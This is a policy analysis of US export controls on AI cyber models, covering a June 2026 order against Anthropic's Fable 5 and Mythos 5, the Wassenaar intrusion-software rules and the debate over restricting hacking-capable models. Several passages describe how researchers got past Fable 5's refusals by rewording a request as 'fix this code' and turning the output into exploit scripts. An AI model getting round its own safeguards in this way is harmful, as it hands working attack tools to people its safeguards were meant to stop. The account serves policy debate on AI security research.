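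Under proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI, large firms would bear most of the burden of a review. Anthropic's proposed duties would apply only to developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. OpenAI also wants to spare startups. Such thresholds protect small companies from paperwork, but a small company with an unusually good hacking model would escape review.

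The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the secrecy without publishing the benchmark. Research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the NSA's assessments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, would publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would add some time and cost, but it would give a rejected hospital or software company a basis for challenging the decision.

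### Political favour and the meaning of "voluntary"

An official who can speed up or delay a launch can use that power to reward friends. There is no public evidence that this happened with GPT-5.6, but Trump's order offers little protection against it. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, and the criteria for choosing partners are not public. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

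Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could challenge its decisions through a fast court review. Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned". Even some opponents of licensing want Congress to write the rules. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, from the newsletter Out of Control, argues against approving AI models the way the US drug regulator approves medicines, but it prefers a statute with clear standards to case-by-case orders.

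The present system may also not be fully voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the order as "voluntary in form". The order's disclaimer of licensing applies only to the section on model reviews, and another section preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the department used that power against Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6.

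OpenAI says its cooperation was voluntary, and it had begun showing officials the model before the action against Anthropic, so fear of an export order can't explain all of that cooperation. But a company that has just seen a rival lose its two best models has a strong reason to agree to whatever officials ask. A statute would at least put what officials can demand in writing, with a deadline and a right of appeal.

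## The case for leaving access open, and the record of intrusion software controls

Many security researchers doubt that keeping a capable model from some people makes everyone safer, which is the assumption behind staged release, identity checks, licences and government reviews. They argue that serious attackers already have tools, so a restriction mainly takes tools away from the defenders who obey it. Defenders have to find the same flaws as attackers and fix them first, which is hard to do with a model that refuses to search for them. Attack and defence also share techniques, so a rule that restricts a technique affects researchers before it affects criminals, because researchers, unlike criminals, work under their own names and ask lawyers what they may send abroad.

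Katie Moussouris has made this case at length. She founded Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the danger lies in the bugs, not the models' capabilities, and that weaker models leave more bugs unfixed. Her argument has considerable merit, but a bug that nobody has found does no harm, and a model that can turn it into a working exploit overnight raises the risk even though the software is no worse than before.

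Not all of these critics want to remove every safeguard. Moussouris would drop the ones most likely to block defenders and add heavily to computing costs. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt, and recommends focusing on the places where people use models, such as cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools. It also recommends spreading open-source defensive tools widely. This is compatible with much of what OpenAI and Anthropic already do to check and monitor accounts. The disagreement is mostly over whether access should be open by default and who should have to justify themselves when a request is ambiguous.

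### The open letter of June 2026

On 14 June 2026, two days after the export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, a group of security experts asked the government to lift the order and re-examine the analysis behind it. The group, led by Facebook's former chief security officer Alex Stamos, made the request in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

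More than 40 people had signed by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They included Moussouris; Rachel Tobac of SocialProof Security; Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the software testing company Veracode; Joe Levy, head of the security company Sophos; and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. The number later passed 100.

SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* gives the signatories' reasons. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They wrote that the bypass that prompted the order only let people do secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability. People could do similar work with GPT-5.5, with Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, or with Kimi 2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They also argued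 that coders and security teams need AI to fix new and old code faster than their adversaries can attack it.

Anthropic had privately shown Moussouris the research paper describing the bypass. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris joked about printing "fix this code" on a T-shirt and labelling it a munition, as opponents of encryption controls did in the 1990s.

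In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns gave a different account of the bypass, saying it let Fable write small proof-of-concept exploits. The two accounts may well describe the same thing, because a script that tests a patch often attacks the flaw and checks that the attack fails. On an unpatched machine, the same attack succeeds. How much that would help a criminal depends on whether the script only crashes the program or takes control of it, which Moussouris does not discuss.

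Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read the paper, so they were describing the bypass second-hand, although Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved. Their claim that the models were "not uniquely good" is stronger for some tasks than for others. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced working exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8, yet the letter treats the two models as similar. The signatories are probably right that many models can review and repair code well enough, which is the work the bypass unlocked, according to Moussouris.

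The letter also raised a concern about AI security research. Axios reported fears that the government was creating unwritten rules for it. If reporting a bypass can lead to a ban on the whole model, researchers who find one have a reason to keep quiet, and developers depend on these reports to fix their safeguards.

### Added risk or capability

The letter's argument rests on a choice about what a government should measure. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. A government can consider how much a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, which would keep controls fairly rare. Or it can control any model that has a sensitive capability, even if other tools offer the same capability. Nearly every leading model has some such capability, so the second approach could cover almost all of them.

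The signatories take the first approach, as does Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, which gives a jailbreak the lowest level if existing tools offer the same help. If a capability is already widely available, restricting one more model heavily burdens American companies and their allies while withholding very little from a determined adversary.

The case for the second approach, the capability test, is stronger than its critics usually admit. Nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model offers something new may act too late. The test is also easier to administer, because measuring added risk requires officials to know what every other model can do that month. Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the expertise, and he suspects that they will drift towards the capability test for that reason, whether or not it is better.

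When Fable 5 came back in July, Moussouris complained that its stricter safeguards were slowing down defenders, as she had predicted. She thought every American developer was now under pressure to make its safeguards oversensitive. She wrote that attackers had kept working with GPT-5.5 and other models. That is likely, but she offered no measurements of what they did in those weeks. In September, Anthropic addressed part of the complaint by loosening the safeguards for Fable 5.1.

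### What the Wassenaar states added in 2013

Moussouris had been through a similar argument before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that keeps common lists of arms and dual-use goods. Its members agree on changes by consensus each December, then write them into their national laws. In the early 2010s, researchers began finding Western-made spyware on the devices of dissidents in the Middle East. The members responded in December 2013 by adding controls related to "intrusion software".

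The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) defines intrusion software in two parts. The first requires that the software be specially designed or modified "to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools,' or to defeat 'protective countermeasures,'" on a computer or network-capable device, such as a phone or smart meter. Monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls. Protective countermeasures include sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the system.

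Second, the software must do at least one of these things:

- extract data from the device, or change system or user data
- modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that it runs instructions from outside

The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run several operating systems on one machine), copy-protection software and software for tracking lost equipment. Spyware plainly meets both parts of the definition. Many exploits do too, including those that a company's own testers write, because the definition applies whether or not the device's owner has agreed.

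The members did not put intrusion software itself on the list. They listed the systems and software that people use to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, and the technology needed to develop it. Suppose a company sells a foreign police force a system for reading suspects' phones:

| Part of the sale | Covered by the 2013 control? |
|---|---|
| **Exploit that breaks into the phone** | No |
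| **Spyware that then runs on the phone** | No |
| **Console that builds the spyware, sends it and communicates with it** | Yes |
| **Software specially made to develop such consoles** | Yes |
| **Unpublished know-how for writing the spyware** | Yes |

Leaving the spyware itself off the list has a practical advantage, because a victim who flew abroad with an infected phone might otherwise have technically exported a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirms that the US rule leaves out even unpublished, ready-to-run exploits, though separate arms export rules may cover military ones.

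The entry on know-how caused much of the trouble. To show a software maker that a flaw is real, a researcher often explains how to exploit it, and that explanation can be the technology needed to develop intrusion software. A researcher in Texas who wrote to a company in Germany about a flaw in its product could therefore be exporting a controlled item. According to Moussouris, the drafters restricted vulnerability disclosure and incident response by accident.

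### The US proposal of May 2015

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its version on 20 May 2015. Companies would have needed a licence to send the listed items anywhere except Canada, and almost none of the usual exceptions would have applied. BIS said the listed products included penetration testing tools, and the listed technology included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

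BIS planned to favour applications to export to most US companies and their subsidiaries, to commercial partners in close allies, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have judged the rest case by case, including on human rights grounds. But it would have presumed refusal for any product that had or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a machine. Testers want tools that can run new exploits because attackers will use them, so the presumption could have affected some of the most useful products. Applicants would also have had to hand over the relevant source code on request.

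The rule could have delayed a multinational company's response to a break-in. If its American staff found an intruder in the network and worked out which exploit the intruder had used, they might have needed a licence before explaining the exploit to colleagues in Singapore. Because of the deemed export rule, they might even have needed one to explain it to an Indian colleague at the next desk. BIS expected to issue broad licences that would cover many such cases in advance. For a company without one, a licence that took two weeks to arrive would have come too late to help with an intruder already in the network.

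BIS seems to have suspected a problem with the rule. It admitted that it did not know the rule's impact and asked whether it would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

The proposed controls on intrusion software drew almost 300 comments. Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three main objections: that the entries were too broad and described their targets poorly, that they would have required licences for a great deal of legitimate security work, and that the control on know-how could have crippled research.

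Civil liberties groups also took part. EFF (2015) published a joint comment whose contributors included the Center for Democracy & Technology and the computer scientist Collin Anderson. Privacy International had cautiously welcomed the 2013 decision, but its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* points out that an export list needs a clear and objective description of each item, which is hard to write when surveillance products resemble legitimate ones.

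### Four years of rewriting, and four more to apply it

The United States did not try to repair its own draft. It went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to change the shared text, and Moussouris served on the American team of technical experts. The members published three main changes in December 2017:

- They replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which describes what a spyware operator's console does.
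- They excluded know-how that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- They excluded software limited to basic updates and upgrades that the system's owner has authorised.

The second change helped researchers most. "Vulnerability disclosure" covers finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them, so long as the purpose is to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" covers exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Without a licence, the researcher in Texas could now write to Germany and the multinational could brief its staff in Singapore.

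BIS published an interim US rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It issued the final version that May, more than eight years after the original Wassenaar decision. European Union members had been applying the 2013 text since the end of 2014.

### License Exception ACE

The US rule controls exports of the listed items to almost every destination, but allows most of them under a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). In the version in force in August 2026, given in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, whether an export qualifies depends on the country, whether the recipient is part of a government, and what the exporter knows about the intended use.

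The table shows how this works for a product that commands intrusion software, such as a penetration testing console, or for the know-how behind it:

| Recipient | Can a US company send it under ACE? |
|---|---|
| **Company or government agency in Japan** | Yes |
| **Bank, insurer or hospital in China** | Yes |
| **Other private company in China** | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
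| **Chinese government agency** | No |
| **Chinese engineer at a US company, not acting for a government** | Yes |
| **Anyone in Iran or Cuba** | No |

"Government" here includes state research institutes, anyone acting on a government's behalf, and utilities in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares. Banks and hospitals don't count, apparently even if the state owns them. The bar on government recipients covers China and every other country that the US lists as a concern for reasons such as national security or weapons proliferation. Israel and Taiwan are on those lists, but their national incident response teams can still receive the items for defensive work.

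Exporters can never use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's permission. This test reflects the difference between attackers and defenders much more closely than anything in the 2013 definition. The control doesn't cover know-how that people exchange to fix a flaw, so an American researcher could tell a Chinese ministry about a flaw in its software without relying on ACE. Published software and technology are also exempt.

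One company complained that under the rule it would have to check whether a foreign bug hunter had government ties before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation. BIS refused to change this because a hostile government could otherwise obtain the tools through a private individual (Federal Register, 2022). Others said the definition of vulnerability disclosure was too narrow, since researchers also share techniques unrelated to any particular flaw. BIS replied that much of that activity was already outside the control, and promised clearer guidance.

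BIS also added the same ban on unauthorised use to the more generous exception for encryption products, so that a company could not avoid the ban by adding encryption to a hacking tool.

### What happened to the spyware trade

Governments introduced the controls in response to companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, so the success of the controls depends largely on what happened to those companies. PoweredbyAI's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article, finds little success.

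Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold intrusion software to several oppressive governments that used it against journalists and human rights activists. Italy nevertheless gave the company a general licence to export around the world. In July 2015, somebody broke into the company and published its internal emails and customer records, and Italy withdrew the licence the following spring. The definition of intrusion software had not changed, so the government could have stopped these sales before the leak.

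The German company FinFisher is the best example of the controls working. After investigators found its spyware on the phones of Turkish government critics, prosecutors spent years investigating whether the company had sold it to Turkey without an export licence. FinFisher shut down in 2022. Prosecutors could investigate this offence only because the controls required a licence.

Intellexa, a group of spyware firms under US sanctions, shifted operations to countries with looser controls, and other makers considered moving to Saudi Arabia for similar reasons. Israel, home to some of the most active makers, does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it has its own licensing system. Its defence ministry approved exports of Pegasus, the best-known spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Membership in the arrangement would have done little to stop these sales if the government wanted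 them to go ahead.

In November 2021, the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to supply it with goods, software or technology covered by the export rules. The department said that NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. The listing restricts what NSO can buy, whereas the Wassenaar control restricts what companies like it can sell, so the listing is little evidence of whether the intrusion software controls work. But it did put pressure on a company that other states' licensing rules had failed to stop. Later that month, the newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. American pressure and months of news coverage about Pegasus probably both contributed.

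The controls did not close the market for commercial intrusion software. The UK's NCSC estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought such software over the previous ten years, a period mostly after the Wassenaar decision. The estimate counts buyers rather than sales, and nobody can say how many countries would have bought the software without licensing.

Partly in response, Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024, a series of talks among governments, companies and civil society groups about commercial hacking tools. In April 2025, participating states produced a code of practice that covers how governments buy, use and oversee these tools, as well as how they license exports. The wider scope is sensible because governments are the spyware makers' main customers. But the code is voluntary, and Israel did not sign the founding declaration.

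The wording of the definition explains very little of this record. The controls gave German prosecutors grounds for a case and gave Italy a licence it could revoke. They failed when a government approved the sale, or when a company could move to a country that would. The spyware trade therefore supports critics of AI export controls more when they doubt governments' political will than when they point to the limits of law. A leading AI developer would also find it much harder to move than a spyware company with a few hundred staff, because it depends on enormous data centres and American chips. Its foreign customers can switch to another supplier more easily, though.

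### Would the definition cover an AI model?

A developer that wants to send a model's weights abroad could begin with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) Flowchart*. Its first question is whether the item is specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software.

A capable model can generate intrusion software, but it isn't intrusion software itself, because nobody built it to hide from antivirus programs or escape a sandbox. If it writes an exploit that escapes a browser's sandbox and runs an attacker's commands, the exploit meets both parts of the definition. It is harder to decide whether the model is "specially designed" to generate such software.

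US export regulations define "specially designed" in two steps. The first covers an item if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for the function on the control list. The second exempts some of those items, including software developed for general purposes, without any particular product in mind.

A general-purpose model does not seem to be specially designed for writing exploits. An official who wanted to control one could argue that it is, because its developer measured how well it wrote exploits, perhaps trained it on security tasks, and knew what it could do before release. The developer could reply that the model writes exploits with the same skills it uses to write payroll software, namely reading code, planning and testing its work. Programmers also use compilers and text editors to make exploits, and nobody thinks those tools are specially designed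 for it.

The case for controlling cyber variants is stronger. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber answers most advanced requests, such as chaining exploits, while the ordinary model refuses nearly all of them, even from vetted users. A company that trains a model to give professional testers working exploits has arguably modified it to generate intrusion software. The testers' permission to attack makes no difference at this stage, because the entry applies regardless of motive. GPT-5.5-Cyber is harder to classify because OpenAI mainly trained it to refuse fewer requests. A lawyer could argue that removing a refusal adds no new function. Officials could answer that a model that always refuses to write exploits doesn't generate any, so removing the refusal does add that function.

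The likely results look odd when set side by side:

| Item | Likely position under the intrusion software control |
|---|---|
| **General-purpose model with strong hacking skills** | Probably outside |
| **Variant trained to write exploits for testers** | Probably inside |
| **Private attack framework built around a general-purpose model** | Inside |
| **The same framework, published for anyone to download** | Outside |
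| **An exploit that any of these writes** | Outside |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, but Mythos 5 has some external filters removed. If that model is general-purpose, removing the filters probably does not make it specially designed for intrusion, so the intrusion software control would cover neither version. Nor would it cover the freely available hacking frameworks that the NCSC is tracking, because published software is exempt. The control would cover a specialised variant that OpenAI already restricts to vetted customers, but miss much of what criminals use.

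A model's unpublished explanation of how to write a particular exploit could count as controlled know-how even if the model itself does not. Whether the explanation is controlled may depend on whether the user wants to fix the flaw being exploited, which the provider often can't tell.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not extend the intrusion software control to general-purpose models. In January 2025, it created a separate entry for model weights, based on computing power. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off access for all of Anthropic's foreign customers and employees by a letter to the company. Under the intrusion software rule, License Exception ACE would have let most of them keep their access.

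### Whether a usable rule can be written

Supporters of licensing find the same history more encouraging, because governments fixed a bad first text after experts explained what was wrong with it. The October 2021 rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 for the 2015 proposal. BIS estimated that the rule would lead to about 170 extra licence applications a year, with paperwork costing $2,520 in total. Moussouris helped to win the exemptions for defenders, and although she uses the story as a warning, it also shows that officials can write such exemptions when experts like her take part.

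Those figures make the rule look slightly better than it was. Commenters had about six weeks in 2021, compared with two months in 2015, and the worst provisions had gone by 2021. One commenter said the cost was grossly underestimated because the rule's complexity would make compliance more expensive, but nobody supplied a better estimate. Lawyers were also less positive about the rule than BIS was. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes ACE as so dependent on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow set of exports. A large security company can pay someone to work through those facts, but a lone researcher may decide not to share the material.

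A more serious objection is that the rule on spyware consoles took eight years. An AI rule that took even one year might describe models that nobody uses any more. Drafters could, however, borrow the earlier rule's exclusions for disclosure and incident response, its favourable treatment of hospitals and banks, and its ban on exports that the seller has reason to think will lead to unauthorised hacking. They would still need a better trigger than "specially designed". Hoefer suggests that one might come from CAISI's existing tests of what leading models can do, including with their safeguards removed, but there is still no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

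The exclusions would be hard to copy into an AI rule. A researcher who reports a flaw to a software maker knows who will receive the report and why, but a model provider that receives a request to "fix this code" may not know whether the code belongs to the user or whether a test script will end up on someone else's server. To apply an exemption for defensive work, the provider would need evidence of who the user is and what they are working on. An export rule that exempted defenders would therefore need something like the identity checks that OpenAI and Anthropic already run and, like those checks, would work poorly for freelancers and small projects that lack the right documents.

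## The US export order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026, three days after launch, the US Commerce Department issued an export order to keep two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days and is the only full-scale trial of export control on a deployed AI model.

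### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5, and officials had not objected. In the Reuters report carried by Dawn, a person close to Anthropic said that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved the launch.

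Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber skills of all the leading models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

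On Friday 12 June, officials demanded that Anthropic take both models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. Washington time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. With immediate effect, the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before transferring the models to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and set no end date for the requirement. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

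By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide, but its other models stayed available. Officials could get this done quickly because Anthropic hosted the models itself.

Stronger identity checks would have helped Anthropic only partly. It could have kept serving individuals who had shown a US passport, but a business customer may have hundreds of employees from dozens of countries using the same service. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed each business customer to check its employees' nationalities and block access for foreign nationals.

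### Two accounts of the same day

The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials, some quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and from David Sacks, a White House adviser who posted about the dispute on X. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises his post. Anthropic published a statement, and people close to the company added details.

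| | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | The bypass opened up Mythos's full cyber abilities, and foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models | The bypass was narrow, and weaker models could do the same things |
| **Warning** | Officials spent hours asking the company to act | The first call came at 1 p.m., with a 90-minute deadline and no details |
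| **Response** | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
| **Reason for the order** | Anthropic's "recklessness" | A misunderstanding |

The two sides' accounts of Anthropic's response may conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw Fable 5 but been willing to repair it. The new classifier took more than two weeks, so withdrawing the model was the only way to comply within the 90-minute deadline. Officials may have interpreted the refusal as a sign that Anthropic did not take the problem seriously, especially as the company was already arguing that the bypass was minor.

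The bypass also does not explain the whole order, because it concerned Fable 5's safeguards and Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which lacked many of those safeguards. The restriction on Mythos 5 makes more sense as a response to the other danger Lutnick named, diversion to foreign military intelligence.

Officials were already worried about that before the launch. They had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get Mythos. The company later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the additions included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's side says it cut the firm off quickly when asked. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was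 no basis for linking it to China.

The government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, according to the news site Semafor, which could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. No evidence for the claim has been published, so it does little to support the order.

Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export order. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether he was right, but the worry about the partner list is a plausible security motive for the order, separate from the dispute.

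Government review before release did not prevent the clash. Fox Business reports that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for Trump's new executive order on AI. But the review was informal, so neither side had a written clearance or set of conditions to cite. A more formal review could have settled beforehand how serious a bypass had to be for the model to be withdrawn, and how long the company would have to fix it.

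### Anthropic's comparison tests

On the evening of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as minor, relatively simple and already known. The company then tested whether other models could match what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers, and published the results on 30 June:

| Model | Found the same vulnerabilities | Wrote the same exploit demonstration |
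|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | Yes | Yes |
| **GPT-5.5** (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes |
| **Kimi K2.7** (Moonshot, open weights) | Yes | Yes |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | Not stated | Yes |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Not stated | Yes |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | Not stated | Yes |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Not stated | Yes |
| **GPT-5.4** (OpenAI) | Not stated | Yes |

Kimi K2.7 matters most here because anyone can download it and no American official can have it switched off. Claude Haiku 4.5 also matters because it is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If Haiku could write the same demonstration, the demonstration required very little of what makes Mythos dangerous.

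Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large stake in the results. It gave no success rates and did not say how many attempts each model needed. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had already obtained. A skilled attacker might have developed the same method further and got more out of Fable 5, while the weaker models could not have produced anything more. Anthropic responds that the bypass reached only the safety margin and exposed no ability specific to Mythos.

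Some outside evidence supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the vulnerability disclosure expert who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities. The company did not disclose the exploit demonstration until 30 June, so officials had slightly more reason to worry on 12 June than its customers knew. But the government has published no test that contradicts Anthropic's results, and on the public evidence Anthropic has the stronger argument about the bypass. Its comparison tests did not address whether it should have offered Mythos 5 to so many foreign partners, and that question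 remains open.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington over the weekend after the order and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks seemed to have stalled. Press reports said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal.

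On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations without needing a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick also cleared foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

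The second letter largely dropped nationality as the test. An Indian engineer at a listed bank could use Mythos 5 because officials had decided to trust the bank. Within two weeks, a rule about foreigners had become a staged release much like the earlier Glasswing, except that the government now had to agree to each partner. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first, presumably because officials could review 100 organisations but not all of Fable 5's users.

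Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June in a third letter, after a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
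- report any malicious activity to the government.

In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised dedicated teams and computing power for joint research with the government, and staff to work alongside official testers before a release. It said it was setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened a programme for outside researchers to submit them.

The main technical change to Fable 5 was the new classifier. Its success rate of over 99% applies only to Amazon's technique and may not hold for others. If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, programmers faced extra false alarms so that Fable 5 would withhold something they could get from Haiku.

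Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the letter. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are also secret, so customers cannot judge how likely another shutdown is.

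### Customers, foreign staff and defenders

Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could switch to Opus 4.8 or a rival's model, so for many the loss was probably an inconvenience. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 had a harder time. Spencer Fane notes that an 18-day suspension falls between the short outages for which service contracts typically offer credits and the long ones after which they may let the customer leave. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

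The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter of 26 June let them use Mythos 5 again, but the restriction on Fable 5 applied to them until 30 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to check the nationality of people who use AI. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that broad restrictions could split security teams, slow down patching and push people towards less visible workarounds.

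Some of the defenders who lost access worked for the US government. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the NSA's red teams, which test the security of government networks by attacking them with permission, could no longer use Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. The agency may still have been able to use earlier versions. It was reportedly among those that had pressed for the controls, so it may have thought the loss was acceptable, or it may not have expected a worldwide shutdown.

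Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* gives an example of what defenders stood to lose. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview, the earlier model, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single version of Firefox. But nobody seems to have counted the flaws that went unfound or unpatched because of the June shutdown. Some teams will have continued with Opus or GPT-5.5, and others will have had a backlog of known flaws to fix in the meantime.

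Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the real goal was to block everyone, Americans included, and that export law was just the tool available. Events on 12 June support this reading. Officials first asked Anthropic to take the models down altogether, and turned to a rule about foreigners only after it declined. If Swire is right, officials intended the worldwide shutdown, and critics who call the order a badly targeted export control have misjudged its goal.

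### Allies and rivals

In early June, the European Union had agreed with Anthropic that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The order cut ENISA off within days. Brussels had to negotiate with the White House to get access back, The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports. After the controls ended, the EU was still seeking access through Glasswing. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

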